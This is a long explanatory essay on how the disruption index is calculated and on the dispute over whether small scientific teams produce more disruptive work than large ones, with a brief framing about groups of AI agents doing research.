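# Team size and breakthroughs, in human science and in groups of AI agents

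## What do "disrupting" and "developing" mean, and how are they measured?

Over the past century, scientists have moved from working mostly alone to working mostly in teams, and the average number of authors on a paper has risen in every major field. Researchers who study science have long asked how this shift affects the kind of work scientists do. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) studied more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects in their influential paper *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*. They found that small teams tend to overturn existing ideas and large teams tend to build on them. *Nature* published the final version in 2019.

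In October 2026 two papers reached opposite conclusions about that finding. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, attributed the small-team advantage largely to a flaw in the measurement. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, defended the finding (Lingfei Wu also co-wrote the original study). Both papers use records of who cites whom, and much of their disagreement is about how to turn those records into a score.

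Researchers call work disruptive when later authors cite it without citing what it built on. They take this as a sign that it replaced its predecessors, as light bulbs replaced candles. They call work developmental when later authors cite it together with its predecessors, which they take as a sign that it extended them. Successive improvements in gasoline refining are a standard example from technology. Some researchers use "consolidating" instead of "developmental".

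### From citations to a score

Scientists list in each paper the earlier works they drew on. These citations form a network in which each paper is a point and each citation is an arrow from the newer paper to the older one. The usual way to judge a paper's importance from this network is to count the arrows that point to it.

Funk and Owen-Smith (2017) pointed out in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change* that this count doesn't distinguish inventions that make existing technology more valuable from those that make it obsolete. They worked with patents, which also cite their predecessors, and proposed looking at what else later inventors cite. If inventors who build on a new patent no longer cite the earlier patents it cites, the new patent has probably displaced those earlier patents. Wu and his co-authors then applied the method to scientific papers.

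The result is the disruption index, or D (also called DI or the CD index). To score a paper, which researchers call the focal paper, one gathers every later paper that cites it or any of its references, and sorts them into three groups:

- N_F is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper and none of its references.
- N_B is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references.
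- N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper.

The score is then

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

Suppose that 6 later papers cite the focal paper but none of its references, 2 cite it and at least one of its references, and 12 cite only the references. Then D = (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 12) = 4/20 = 0.20. D is the average score of the later papers, where each paper in the first group counts as +1, each in the second as −1, and each in the third as 0. It is therefore +1 if all the later papers are in the first group and −1 if they are all in the second.

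The 12 papers that do not cite the focal paper affect the size of D but not its sign. If there were 92 of them, D would fall from 0.20 to 0.04. D can also be calculated in two steps. Among the 8 papers that cite the focal paper, the balance in favour of disruption is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. For each of those 8, there are 1.5 papers that do not cite it, so D is 0.5 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.20. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, use an approximation of this form. They point out that citations are so unevenly spread that a paper's most-cited reference accounts for nearly all of the competing citations. In practice, then, D mostly reflects whether a paper has displaced its most-cited reference.

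Two patents from Funk and Owen-Smith's study are near opposite ends of the scale. In the early 1980s Columbia University patented a way to insert foreign genes into the cells of complex organisms, which became one of the foundations of biotechnology. Nearly 340 later patents cited it by 2010. Only one of those also cited the earlier patents it built on, and only 14 other patents cited those earlier patents alone, so D was 0.95. Monsanto's patent on a soybean that tolerates the company's own herbicide drew 150 citations, all from patents that also cited something the soybean patent had built on. Its D was −0.85. The soybean patent also drew attention to those older patents, whose citations rose from an average of 2.44 a year each to 15.28.

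Scores this extreme are rare. Among the 41 million papers that Li and his co-authors analysed, a score above 0.02 put a paper in the most disruptive 5 percent, so the 0.20 in the worked example would be high for a real paper.

### When to stop counting, and whom to count

D changes as citations come in, so a score depends on the citation window, which is the number of years after publication during which citations count. Funk and Owen-Smith mostly used five years, because citations to most patents peak within that time. Five years was too short for Google's PageRank patent, which covers a way of ranking web pages by the links they receive. Inventors at first mostly cited its predecessors instead, and the patent scored 0.16 five years after its issue in 2001. By 2010 its score had reached 0.37. Long windows can show this slow displacement, but they limit a study to old work. To compare windows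 of up to 30 years, Huang and Xie had to use only papers from before 1990.

For papers, team size is the number of listed authors. Huang and Xie use this definition but note that collaboration can be defined in other ways. For patents, team size is the number of named inventors. For software, Wu and colleagues used GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted people as team members if they had made more edits than the project's average contributor. Wu and colleagues also treated a team member's copying of another project's code as a citation.

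An author list is a rough guide to who did the work. Someone who led the project for years counts the same as someone who supplied a single sample. With AI, the list can become useless. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, discusses OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. The paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author, so the usual count gives a team size of one. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to singling out the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof because he thought the whole company deserved credit.

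### What a citation has to mean

D measures displacement only if a citation records a real intellectual debt. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, call this a strong assumption, and it sometimes fails because authors also cite to persuade, to criticise, or because everyone in the field cites the same paper. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) describes a survey in which 9,380 authors explained 17,154 citations, 54 percent of which reflected little or no influence.

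That figure is less damaging to D than it looks, because the empty citations went mainly to obscure papers. Citations to famous papers more often reflected real influence, and D relies more on these because it depends mostly on a paper's most-cited reference. Some direct evidence also shows that D agrees with expert judgement. For the 2019 study, the researchers asked 20 scientists in five countries to name papers that had disrupted their fields and papers that had developed them. Li and colleagues report that the disruptive papers had an average D of 0.21 and the developmental ones an average of −0.011. If one picks a paper at random from each group, the disruptive one has the higher score about 83 percent of the time. The panel was small, though, and the interviewers had given the scientists examples of each kind to start from.

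Larrègue and Gingras (2026) question the index in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, using data from another study that relied on it. In those data, Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with a positive D, at 57.5 and 56 percent, while China had 26.9 percent. They doubt that the high shares reflect many breakthroughs in Iraq and Nigeria, and suggest that scientists in small or poorly funded systems may instead have different citing habits, such as citing local work where others would cite the international standard.

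I don't think this makes D worthless. Random variation in citing habits will mostly average out over millions of papers. But if large teams differ systematically from small ones in how they cite, that difference will not average out, and it can look exactly like a difference in disruption.

### Novelty, impact and breakthroughs

The index measures something narrower than the originality, importance or brilliance that people often mean by "disruptive", and a paper's score can differ from how it would rate on any of these.

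Novelty is how much an idea differs from earlier work when it appears, whatever happens to it afterwards. Li and his co-authors give the example of a microwave oven combined with a television, which would be new but would replace neither the microwave nor the television. Researchers often measure novelty by checking whether a paper cites unusual combinations of journals. They can do this on the day of publication, but they need later citations to calculate D.

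A paper can also have a high D but rate as conventional on the journal-based measure. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which laid the foundation for computer science, has a D of 0.71, but it rates as conventional because it cites only seven works, all standard reading for a logician of the time. Few people would call Turing's idea unoriginal, so this case also shows the limits of measuring novelty from a reference list. Among the 41 million papers they studied, Li and his co-authors found that those with more unusual references tended to have lower D.

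Two papers can have similar citation impact, meaning the number of citations they receive, but differ in how disruptive they are. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021) compares two papers that each drew more than a hundred citations within five years. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA was disruptive because it quickly made a rival three-stranded model obsolete. Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the behaviour of electrons was developmental because it extended a theory that later authors went on citing alongside it. Larrègue and Gingras point out that three later papers are enough to make a work "disruptive". If two cite the work without its references and one cites it along with them, D is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

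A breakthrough here means a result that experts recognise as a major advance, so that three-citation paper would not count as one. Breakthroughs have to be measured separately, for example by prizes or specialists' lists. They can be disruptive or developmental. The atomic force microscope, for example, greatly improved on earlier instruments and could make images of living organisms, but its patent scored only 0.09 for disruption because it built on the scanning tunnelling microscope and cited it.

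Developmental breakthroughs are not rare either. Lin and colleagues calculated D for 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers, and 107 of them (21 percent) had negative scores. One was the 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation in sodium atoms, which later became a test case in the dispute over the index. Compared with ordinary papers, the Nobel papers were more than ten times as common among highly disruptive work, three to six times as common among strongly developmental work, and scarce near zero. Lin and her co-authors conclude that the size of D helps to separate major advances from ordinary ones, while its sign indicates whether an advance is disruptive or developmental. The conclusion about size, but not the one about sign, is partly built into the formula, because a paper that attracts many more citations than its references tends to score far from zero, and prize-winning papers attract many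 citations.

The case for development is, if anything, stronger in technology. Funk and Owen-Smith cite economic research that attributes most of the economic and social benefit of technical progress to improvements in existing technologies. So even if large teams mainly develop existing work, they don't necessarily contribute less.

These distinctions now matter beyond human science because groups of AI agents are doing a growing share of research. An agent is one running instance of an AI model that can take actions such as searching, running code and sending messages. Human teams form partly by accident, through careers, friendships and grants, but someone who runs a group of agents chooses how many there are and how they work together, so knowing what difference those choices make is directly useful to them.

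## What did the 2019 study of team size find?

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans collected more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, mostly from 1954 to 2014. They calculated disruption scores for these works and compared the averages across team sizes. Nobody assigned scientists to teams of different sizes, so a difference in the averages could come from team size itself or from something correlated with it.

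### The data

| | Papers | Patents | Software projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Web of Science, a database of journal articles | US Patent and Trademark Office | GitHub |
| Collection | 44 million, 42 million of them from 1954–2014 | 5 million from 1976–2014 | 16 million from 2011–2014 |
| Works in the main comparison | 24.2 million | 2.5 million | 26,900 |
| What counts as a citation | A reference in a later article | A reference by a later patent's applicant | Copying of the project's code by a core member of another project |
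| Fall in average disruption from 1 to 50 members | 70 percentile points | 30 percentile points | 50 percentile points |

The main comparison covers about 27 million works, well under half of the collection. A paper without citations has no useful score, and the patent records distinguish applicants' citations from examiners' only after 2001.

Wu and colleagues left out the examiners' citations because examiners list technologies that compete with an invention, while applicants list the ones it builds on. The reason is sensible, but the result for patents depends on this exclusion. In the 2017 version of the study, which compared the two kinds of citation for patents from 2009, disruption fell with team size when measured with applicants' citations and rose when measured with examiners' citations.

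The software data, in which copying code is treated as a citation, are the weakest of the three. Wu and colleagues' network contains only 26,900 of the 16 million projects, with about four links per project. With so few links, later projects must rarely copy both a project and its sources, and 69 percent of the projects got the maximum score of 1.

### How much disruption falls

Wu and colleagues ranked the works by D and mostly reported percentiles. A paper at the 90th percentile is more disruptive than 90 percent of the others. The average percentile fell with each additional team member, and the table lists how far it had fallen by 50 members.

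The decline already appears as teams grow from one to ten people, as John Walsh, who studies the sociology of science and innovation, pointed out to The Conversation. Teams of that size account for 98 percent of the papers and 99 percent of the patents and software projects, so the decline doesn't depend on the rare teams of 50.

The contrast is sharper among the most disruptive 5 percent of papers. That group included 8.6 percent of solo papers but only 1.4 percent of papers with ten authors, so a solo paper was about six times as likely to be highly disruptive. Solo papers were 72 percent more likely to be in the group than papers in general (8.6 against 5 percent). Physics World's *Avoid large groups to be a disruptive scientist* (2019) reported the 72 percent as a comparison with teams of five, and the wording in *Nature* can easily be read that way.

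Percentiles can make small differences look large, because most papers score very close to zero. Review articles have an average D of −0.0009, and the original papers they review have an average of 0.0008. This gap is tiny on a scale from −1 to +1, but it spans the 46th to the 77th percentile. In the 2017 version of their study, Wu and colleagues estimated that each additional author is associated with a drop in D of 0.00027, or about 0.0024 between one author and ten. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) objects that percentiles obscure how small the effect is. The objection is fair for the average paper but weaker for highly disruptive papers, where the sixfold difference would matter even if the averages barely changed.

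### Why teams can also win on citations

Teams produce more highly cited work than individuals, which can seem to contradict these results. In science and engineering, team papers received 1.7 times as many citations on average as solo papers in 1955, and 2.1 times as many by 2000. Solo authors still wrote the most exceptionally cited papers in these fields in the 1950s, but teams had overtaken them by 2000. In the 2019 study, Wu and colleagues found a similar advantage for teams, with ten-author papers 50 percent more likely than average to be among the most cited 5 percent.

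Both findings can be true because a citation count includes every paper that cites the work, while D depends on whether those papers also cite the work's references. Suppose a solo paper has 10 citations, 7 of them from papers that don't cite its references, and a ten-author paper has 20 citations, 6 of them from papers that don't cite its references. The ten-author paper has twice the impact, but most researchers who cite it treat it as an addition to earlier work.

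Team size made the most difference to disruption among highly cited papers. Those from small teams were the most disruptive of all, and those from large teams were the most developmental. Part of this may come from the formula, since a paper with few citations usually scores near zero regardless of team size. Still, the small-team advantage isn't confined to obscure papers that happened to get a high score from a handful of citations.

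### Older sources and later recognition

Wu and colleagues also found that small teams cited older and less popular work than large teams did. Of solo papers, 7.2 percent were among the 5 percent of papers with the oldest references, compared with 1.6 percent of ten-author papers. The typical difference is smaller. For papers from 2010, their fitted curve implies that the references in a ten-author paper are about 15 percent younger than those in a solo paper. Patents and software showed the same tendencies.

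Ignorance probably doesn't explain why large teams build less on older literature. Wu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a larger group can hardly know less of that literature than a smaller one, so large teams must be choosing not to build on it. Larger teams do combine a wider range of fields, but only up to about ten authors. Unusual combinations of journals in the reference list became slowly more common up to that size, then fell sharply to below the level of solo papers.

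Small teams' tendency to cite less popular work is only partly independent evidence that they are more disruptive. D mostly reflects whether a paper has displaced its most-cited reference, and an obscure reference is easier to displace than a famous one. On the project's website, *Small Teams Disrupt*, Lingfei Wu compares papers to stars that can outshine the ones behind them. He writes that if small teams are more disruptive, they should build on older and less visible work. The data confirmed this prediction, but some of the agreement may come from how D works.

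Recognition also comes later for small teams. Researchers call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it gets little attention for years and then a burst of citations. Wu and colleagues measured this with an existing index and found that papers by one or two people ranked, on average, at twice the percentile of papers by ten. Developmental papers were more likely to be among the most cited 1 percent over the first 20 years, but disruptive papers were more likely to be there after 30. Disruptive papers were also more likely to be among the least cited 10 percent at almost every stage, so disruptive work is a poor choice for a scientist who needs results within a few years.

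Some of the late attention comes from large teams. Wu and colleagues selected 2,640 highly cited sleeping beauties by teams of up to three people and found that large teams made up a growing share of the teams citing them. They describe this as a ripple effect, in which large teams' later successes build on small teams' ideas. This is plausible, but the growing share is weak evidence for it. Teams of up to three people wrote 91 percent of papers in 1954 and only 37 percent in 2014, so large teams would have made up a growing share of the teams citing almost any paper.

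### What they controlled for

Small teams may do different kinds of work from large ones. A mathematician can write a paper alone, while a particle accelerator takes thousands of people. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within narrower groups of papers. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) lists thirteen checks, some of this kind.

The decline held in each period the study examined and in about 90 percent of disciplines. The researchers also ran the comparison separately for 10,907 journals and found a decline in 86 percent of them. The only consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science. Researchers in these fields publish mainly in conference proceedings, which the Web of Science data did not include, so the study provides little evidence about team size in computing research.

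Wu and colleagues used the absence of figures as a rough sign that a paper was theoretical rather than empirical. Disruption fell with team size both in papers with figures and in papers without them. It also fell with team size among review articles, under several variants of the index, and when they excluded self-citations, which made up about a tenth of all citations.

Scientists who like to work alone may also be more inclined to challenge their fields, which could explain some of the effect. To test this, Wu and colleagues checked whether the same person's papers were less disruptive when they had more co-authors. In the 2017 version, each additional author was associated with a drop of 0.00018 in D within the same scientist's work, compared with 0.00027 when they didn't separate scientists, so about two-thirds of the effect remained. When they also accounted for each paper's subject,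 using 100 variables derived from its title and abstract, the drop was 0.00017, or a little over 60 percent of the original.

Those 2017 estimates did not control for year of publication. This matters because the average number of authors rose from 2 to 5.5 between 1954 and 2014, while average disruption fell. In the *Nature* version, Wu and colleagues controlled for year, broad field and author together, and larger teams still scored lower. But the chart of these estimates covers teams of up to ten, and its scale ends only 6 percentile points below solo papers. The 70-point fall between one author and 50 comes from raw averages that mix fields and decades. As the paper's summary states, "most of the effect" survives the comparison within individuals, but the surviving effect is much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

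The comparison within individuals has other limits. Many scientists share a name, and in tests a little under 80 percent of the matches between papers and people were correct. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours authors in large teams, because it uses shared co-authors to identify people. The same scientist may pursue a speculative idea with one colleague and join a large group for a planned experiment. Wu and colleagues conceded in 2017 that their subject variables might miss such differences between projects.

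Anita Woolley, who studies teamwork at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Scientist that the study was "really carefully done" and that she found it "pretty compelling" that the effect survived. Leibel and Bornmann later noted that the main regression did not adjust for a paper's number of references or citations. Wu and colleagues did check papers with different citation counts separately, but none of the thirteen checks deals with the number of references.

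### Why might small teams be more disruptive?

Citation data show what teams produced and which works they cited, but not how they chose their projects. The explanations from the researchers and outside commentators therefore go beyond what the study tested.

Several of them pointed to risk. Walsh told The Conversation that a small team has less to lose by taking a chance because it has less money invested and fewer careers at stake. According to Wu and colleagues, a large team needs a steady flow of funding and success to pay its bills, so failure does it more harm. James Evans, the sociologist who led the study, added in Physics World that small teams can't compete with large ones at extending established work. They therefore have more to gain from trying something else. The study didn't measure how much risk teams were willing to take. On *Small Teams Disrupt*, Wu says only that the connection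 with risk is likely.

How groups reach agreement could also matter. Evans told The Conversation that members of a large team have to find common ground, which tends to be "yesterday's hits". Wu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people in groups came up with fewer ideas, remembered less of what they had learned, and rejected outside views more often. Steve Kozlowski, an organisational psychologist, stressed how hard it is to coordinate a team, which gets harder when members come from disciplines with different assumptions.

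Large teams' preference for recent, popular sources fits this account, but it would look much the same if they agreed easily and chose safe projects to protect their funding, so the data can't distinguish the two explanations. Walsh also noted that nobody knows whether small teams start with bolder ideas or just change direction faster when they find something unexpected.

Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute suggested that team size may not be a cause. A new idea starts with a few people, and if it survives early scrutiny, it attracts more money and more scientists. Small and large teams would then be working on the same idea at different stages. For example, the paper on the detection of gravitational waves had more than 1,000 authors and led to a Nobel Prize, but Evans said the work "could possibly have been the most conservative experiment in history", because it tested a hypothesis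 that Albert Einstein had proposed alone a century earlier.

If Galesic is right, disruption would fall with team size even if adding people to a project didn't change its results. Comparing each scientist's work on small and large teams doesn't rule this out, since the same person can work on a new idea with a friend and on a mature one with fifty colleagues. Galesic's explanation would also lead us to expect the ripple effect, if that effect is real.

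One result in the study suggests that small size alone does not make a team disruptive. Wu and colleagues examined 477,702 papers from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged money from major government funders in the United States, Europe, China, Germany and Japan. Among these papers, small teams were just as developmental as large ones. The researchers suggest that reviewers may favour cautious proposals, that applicants may write cautious proposals because they expect this, or that a small team may lose its flexibility once it has to answer for a funded plan. They did not test these explanations against each other. If any of them is right, the freedom to pursue an odd idea matters at least as much as team size.

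### The advice to funders

Disruptive papers by teams of up to three people were nearly three times as common among Nobel Prize-winning papers as in a comparison group from the same journals. Among papers funded by the US National Science Foundation, they were only about half as common as among papers that acknowledged no funding. In *Nature*, the three researchers recommended that science policy support teams of different sizes. They warned that, given how funded small teams performed, grants aimed at small teams might not be enough to preserve what makes those teams useful.

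Evans went further in interviews, arguing in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that funders should act like venture capitalists and back many small, "largely disconnected" efforts, knowing that most will fail. Some experiments, such as those at the Large Hadron Collider, need a single enormous collaboration. For other complex problems, he and his co-authors thought a collection of independent small teams might do better than a large consortium.

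Outside researchers broadly agreed that small teams deserved more support. Jeff Nickerson of Stevens Institute of Technology called the findings "a cautionary tale" about what science may be losing, in Axios' *Where disruptive ideas come from* (2019). Pierre Azoulay of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted funders to stop requiring collaboration as a condition of their grants. Jason Owen-Smith, who helped devise the disruption index, told The Scientist that the study was not an argument against large teams, because science needs some people to strengthen existing ideas and others to challenge them.

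The data support the advice to fund disconnected teams less than the advice to fund small ones. Wu and colleagues recorded how many people were behind each paper, but not how many teams were working on the same problem or whether those teams knew about each other's work. Ten separate teams might beat one large team because each is more likely to produce a disruptive result, or because ten attempts that don't copy each other are less likely to fail in the same way. The study offers evidence only for the first reason.

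## Does the small-team advantage survive statistical controls?

The missing check on the number of references is a serious gap, because a paper's references determine which later papers enter the formula for D, and large teams usually cite more works than small ones. Huang and Xie argue that this difference produces the apparent small-team advantage. Other researchers raised the problem two years earlier, and the two sides of that dispute also reached opposite conclusions.

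### How longer reference lists lower D

In the worked example, N_F is 6, N_B is 2 and N_R is 12, so D is 0.20. Suppose the authors had reported the same discovery but added a standard textbook and a well-known review to their reference list. One of the 6 papers happens to cite the textbook too, so it moves from N_F to N_B. Another 20 papers cite the textbook or the review but not the focal paper, so N_R rises from 12 to 32. Then

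D = (5 − 3) / (5 + 3 + 32) = 2/40 = 0.05

D has fallen by three-quarters, although the science is the same and the same eight papers cite it.

Half of this change comes from the eight papers that cite the focal paper. Their balance in favour of disruption drops from 0.5 to 0.25, which halves D. The other half comes from the competing papers, which rise from 1.5 to 4 for each paper that cites the focal paper. This raises the divisor from 2.5 to 5 and halves D again. Adding competing papers only pulls D towards zero, but moving a paper from N_F to N_B always lowers D, and enough such moves make it negative.

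D can also fall when the focal paper's reference list stays the same. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli compare two hypothetical papers that differ only in how many other papers cite one of their references. D is 0.69 when that number is typical of the 1980s and 0.45 when it is typical of the 2000s.

The total number of citations in the scientific literature grows by about 5 percent a year, a trend called citation inflation. It happens because scientists publish more papers and put more references in each. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020.

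They argue that D shrinks towards zero because reference lists are getting longer, not because there are more papers. A later paper can cite the focal paper only once, so the number of papers that cite it should grow in step with n, the number of papers scientists publish each year. The number of competing papers should grow with total citations, which equal n times r, the average length of a reference list. The ratio of competing papers to citing papers should therefore grow with r but not with n, and a higher ratio brings D closer to zero.

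Petersen and colleagues checked this with simulated citation networks that contained no differences in scientific quality. Average D fell as reference lists grew. When they froze the lists at 34 references but let the number of papers keep growing, the decline reversed.

Citation inflation could create a false link between team size and disruption in two ways. Teams and reference lists both grew over the decades, so an analysis that pools old and new papers will make large teams look less disruptive. Researchers can fix this by comparing papers from the same year. But if large teams cite more than small teams in the same year, the false link will remain. Petersen and his co-authors suggest that large teams cite more partly because they write longer papers and partly because more authors want to cite their own work.

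### A test within one journal

Petersen and colleagues tested whether longer reference lists affect real scores by comparing two formats of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). From 2011, authors could choose between the usual printed format and PNAS Plus, a longer online-only format. Editors and reviewers treated both formats alike. Of 18,644 articles from 2011 to 2015, about one in eight were in the longer format. These averaged 57 references, compared with 41 for the others, but the two groups had similar numbers of authors and citations.

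The researchers ignored the sign of D and measured only its distance from zero. The PNAS Plus articles scored slightly closer to zero, and the difference in reference counts accounted for the whole gap. Their estimate implies that doubling a paper's references moves its score about 0.0027 closer to zero. That is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the average. (They give 0.6, which would fit a 2.7-fold increase in references.)

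This is good evidence that the length of the reference list affects the index, although authors chose the format themselves, and a study that needs more pages may differ in other ways. It is weaker evidence about team size. The researchers dropped the sign of the scores, so their comparison shows that longer lists make scores less extreme, but not that they make papers look developmental.

They then examined team size in 7.8 million journal articles from 1995 to 2015, using a five-year citation window. They compared each paper's D with the average for its journal and year. They also adjusted for the numbers of references and citations using regression, which estimates how a score changes with one factor while holding others fixed.

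After the controls, D had almost no relationship with team size. The relationship changed from negative to positive at eight authors, and teams of 25 scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than teams of two. The three researchers consider this difference no larger than noise. Doubling the number of references changed D by about the same amount.

Their choice of papers may have contributed to this result. They left out papers with fewer than 10 or more than 200 references, papers with more than 25 authors, and papers with no citations or more than 1,000 within five years. They kept only papers from the 1,000 largest journals, and dropped any paper whose D was five or more standard deviations from its journal's average for that year.

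The minimum of 10 references is sensible because databases often miss references, and a cited paper with no recorded references automatically gets a D of 1. But the minimum also removes real discoveries. Jorge Hirsch's 2005 paper, which is recent enough for this sample, had only 6 references. It introduced the h-index, a popular measure of a scientist's output, and Leibel and Bornmann describe it as disruptive because it launched a new line of research. Watson and Crick's paper on DNA also had 6 references, but it is too old for the sample.

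The cut-off for extreme scores is more worrying. It removed only 0.66 percent of the papers, or about 52,000, but because most papers score very close to zero, those 52,000 probably include many of the most disruptive ones. The small-team advantage in the 2019 study was largest among the most disruptive papers. Some of the removed papers will be database errors and others strongly developmental papers, so it's hard to guess how the result would change if they were all kept.

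### Does a five-year window hide small teams' disruption?

Lin and colleagues replied in 2025 that the main problem was the five-year citation window. Small teams' papers tend to gain recognition late, so a window that short would miss much of their disruptive effect.

They first used a model from an earlier paper by Petersen and co-authors, which adjusts for references, citations and year of publication. They applied it to 1.9 million papers from six different years between 1995 and 2019 and counted citations up to 2020, so the citation windows ranged from 1 to 25 years. With a five-year window, they too found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive. With a window of about ten years, larger teams became less disruptive than smaller ones, and they were still less disruptive at 20 and 25 years. A second model, which allows for curved relationships and estimates each team size separately,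 gave the same pattern for windows of 5 and 20 years.

In this design, the papers with the longest windows are also the oldest, so a change in how scientists worked between 1995 and 2015 could look like an effect of the window. To rule this out, Lin and colleagues scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 with both a short and a long window and got almost identical results. This is their best evidence, because the teams and their reference lists are the same in both calculations.

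However, they didn't rerun the version that measures each paper against its journal's average, because they didn't expect it to differ much. Petersen and his co-authors found the change of sign at eight authors using that version, so the reply does not quite reproduce the result it disputes.

In October 2026 Lin and Wu, now working with Lulin Yang, tried a simpler control. From 9.4 million articles, they compared only those with the same number of references (20, 30 or 40). At each of these counts, papers with several authors were more likely than solo papers to be among the most developmental 5 percent, and the difference was especially large for teams of ten or more.

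The length of reference lists can't explain a difference between papers with equally long lists, but publication year and citation counts could. The articles date from 1900 to 2015, and the paper describes no adjustment for year in this comparison. Large teams were rare for most of that time, so the comparison is partly between recent papers and old ones. Large teams' papers also attract more citations, which tends to push D further from zero in either direction.

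Lin and colleagues also report that among papers with the same team size, average D shows no consistent trend as reference lists get longer. This finding and the PNAS comparison can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Longer lists could pull both positive and negative scores toward zero while barely moving the average.

### Running all the models

The two sides had used different databases, citation windows, adjustments and exclusions, so nobody could tell which difference caused their disagreement. Leibel and Bornmann tried to find out with a multiverse analysis, in which researchers list the defensible options at each step and run every combination instead of choosing one statistical model.

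Their list had five versions of D, four citation windows, and four yes-or-no choices: whether to adjust for citations, whether to adjust for references, whether to exclude papers with extremely high counts of either, and whether to compare each author's papers only with that author's other papers. This makes 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 320 models.

They ran all 320 on 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005. To avoid missing references, they used only papers whose references were all in the database. This left an unusual sample, with about four-fifths of the papers from biology and medicine.

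Leibel and Bornmann reproduced both earlier results in these data. Each additional author lowered D by 0.024 standard deviations under the 2019 study's choices and raised it by 0.006 under Petersen's, so the choice of model alone was enough to reverse the conclusion. Of all 320 models, 222 showed a statistically significant negative effect of team size, 38 a significant positive one, and 60 no clear effect.

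The table lists how much each choice moved the estimate on average, in standard deviations of D per additional author. A plus sign means the choice made large teams look more disruptive.

| Choice | Average change in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Require five shared references, not one, to count a later paper in N_B | +0.0077 |
| Compare each author's papers only with that author's other papers | −0.0075 |
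| Adjust for citation counts | +0.0049 |
| Count citations up to 2023, not for five years | +0.0017 |
| Adjust for reference counts | +0.0013 |
| Exclude papers with extremely high counts | +0.0007 |

The version of D that requires five shared references is meant to ignore routine citations, such as the textbook citation in the worked example. Using this version, comparing papers by the same author (as the 2019 study also did) and adjusting for citations affected the result far more than adjusting for references, which had been central to the dispute.

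Lin and colleagues found that longer citation windows made the effect of team size negative, but here longer windows moved the average estimate slightly in the opposite direction. The window's influence may depend on the other choices, so it probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Excluding extreme papers had little effect, but this removed only 17 papers, none of them for having an extreme D, so it doesn't resolve the objection to Petersen's sample.

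Leibel and Bornmann narrowed the 320 models to those they considered better, discarding any that used a five-year window, didn't adjust for citations, or didn't compare authors with themselves. In the preprint of their study, this left 60 models. Of these, 58 gave a significant negative effect, and none gave a significant positive one. The average effect was a drop of 0.0091 standard deviations per additional author, and the estimates ranged from almost zero to a drop of 0.0154.

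All 60 models use the same papers and share several choices, so they are not independent tests. The agreement of 58 of them therefore doesn't mean there is a 97 percent chance that the effect is real. *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, warns against reading the share of models in this way. Each paper also appears in the data once for every author in the sample who worked on it, which Leibel and Bornmann acknowledge makes their estimates look more precise than they are.

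Leibel and Bornmann still had good reason to discard weak models. According to LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), the sociologist has shown that including unjustified models in a multiverse analysis can greatly exaggerate uncertainty. But the conclusion depends on whether Leibel and Bornmann discarded the right ones.

### Why do large teams cite more?

Whether researchers should adjust for the number of references depends on why large teams cite more. If the number of references is a confounder, meaning that it influences both team size and disruption, researchers should adjust for it because it can create a false link between the two. If it is a mediator, meaning a step through which team size affects disruption, adjusting for it removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

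Suppose solo papers have an average D of 0.0010 and ten-author papers average 0.0004, a gap of 0.0006. Suppose also that the ten-author papers cite twice as many works, and that the gap shrinks to 0.0002 when we compare only papers with reference lists of the same length.

If large teams cite more because their projects build on more earlier work, their longer reference lists are part of what makes their work developmental. The true gap is then 0.0006, and the adjustment removes two-thirds of it. If they cite more because their papers are longer or because every author adds a few favourites, the true gap is 0.0002 and the rest is measurement error. The reference count isn't a confounder in this case either, because team size still causes the longer list, but the list changes the score without changing the science. Both explanations fit the same figures for team size, references and D, so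 a regression on those three quantities can't show which is right.

Both explanations are probably partly true. Leibel and Bornmann suggest that Hirsch's 6 references may reflect a general pattern in which people with radically new ideas have few predecessors to cite. The PNAS articles suggest that a reference list can grow because the format has room for it. Self-citation can't be the whole explanation, because the decline in the 2019 study remained after the researchers removed self-citations.

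Leibel and Bornmann could not decide between the two explanations either, so they ran every model both with and without the adjustment for references. As the table shows, the adjustment moved the estimate by only 0.0013 on average, about a seventh of the average effect in their 60 preferred models. The most negative and least negative of those 60 estimates both came from models without the adjustment, so all the estimates with it fell in between. In this sample, then, the sign of the effect doesn't depend on why large teams cite more. The adjustment might move the estimate by a different amount in a broader sample, because they also excluded papers with fewer than 10 references, and D is most sensitive to the length of very short reference lists.

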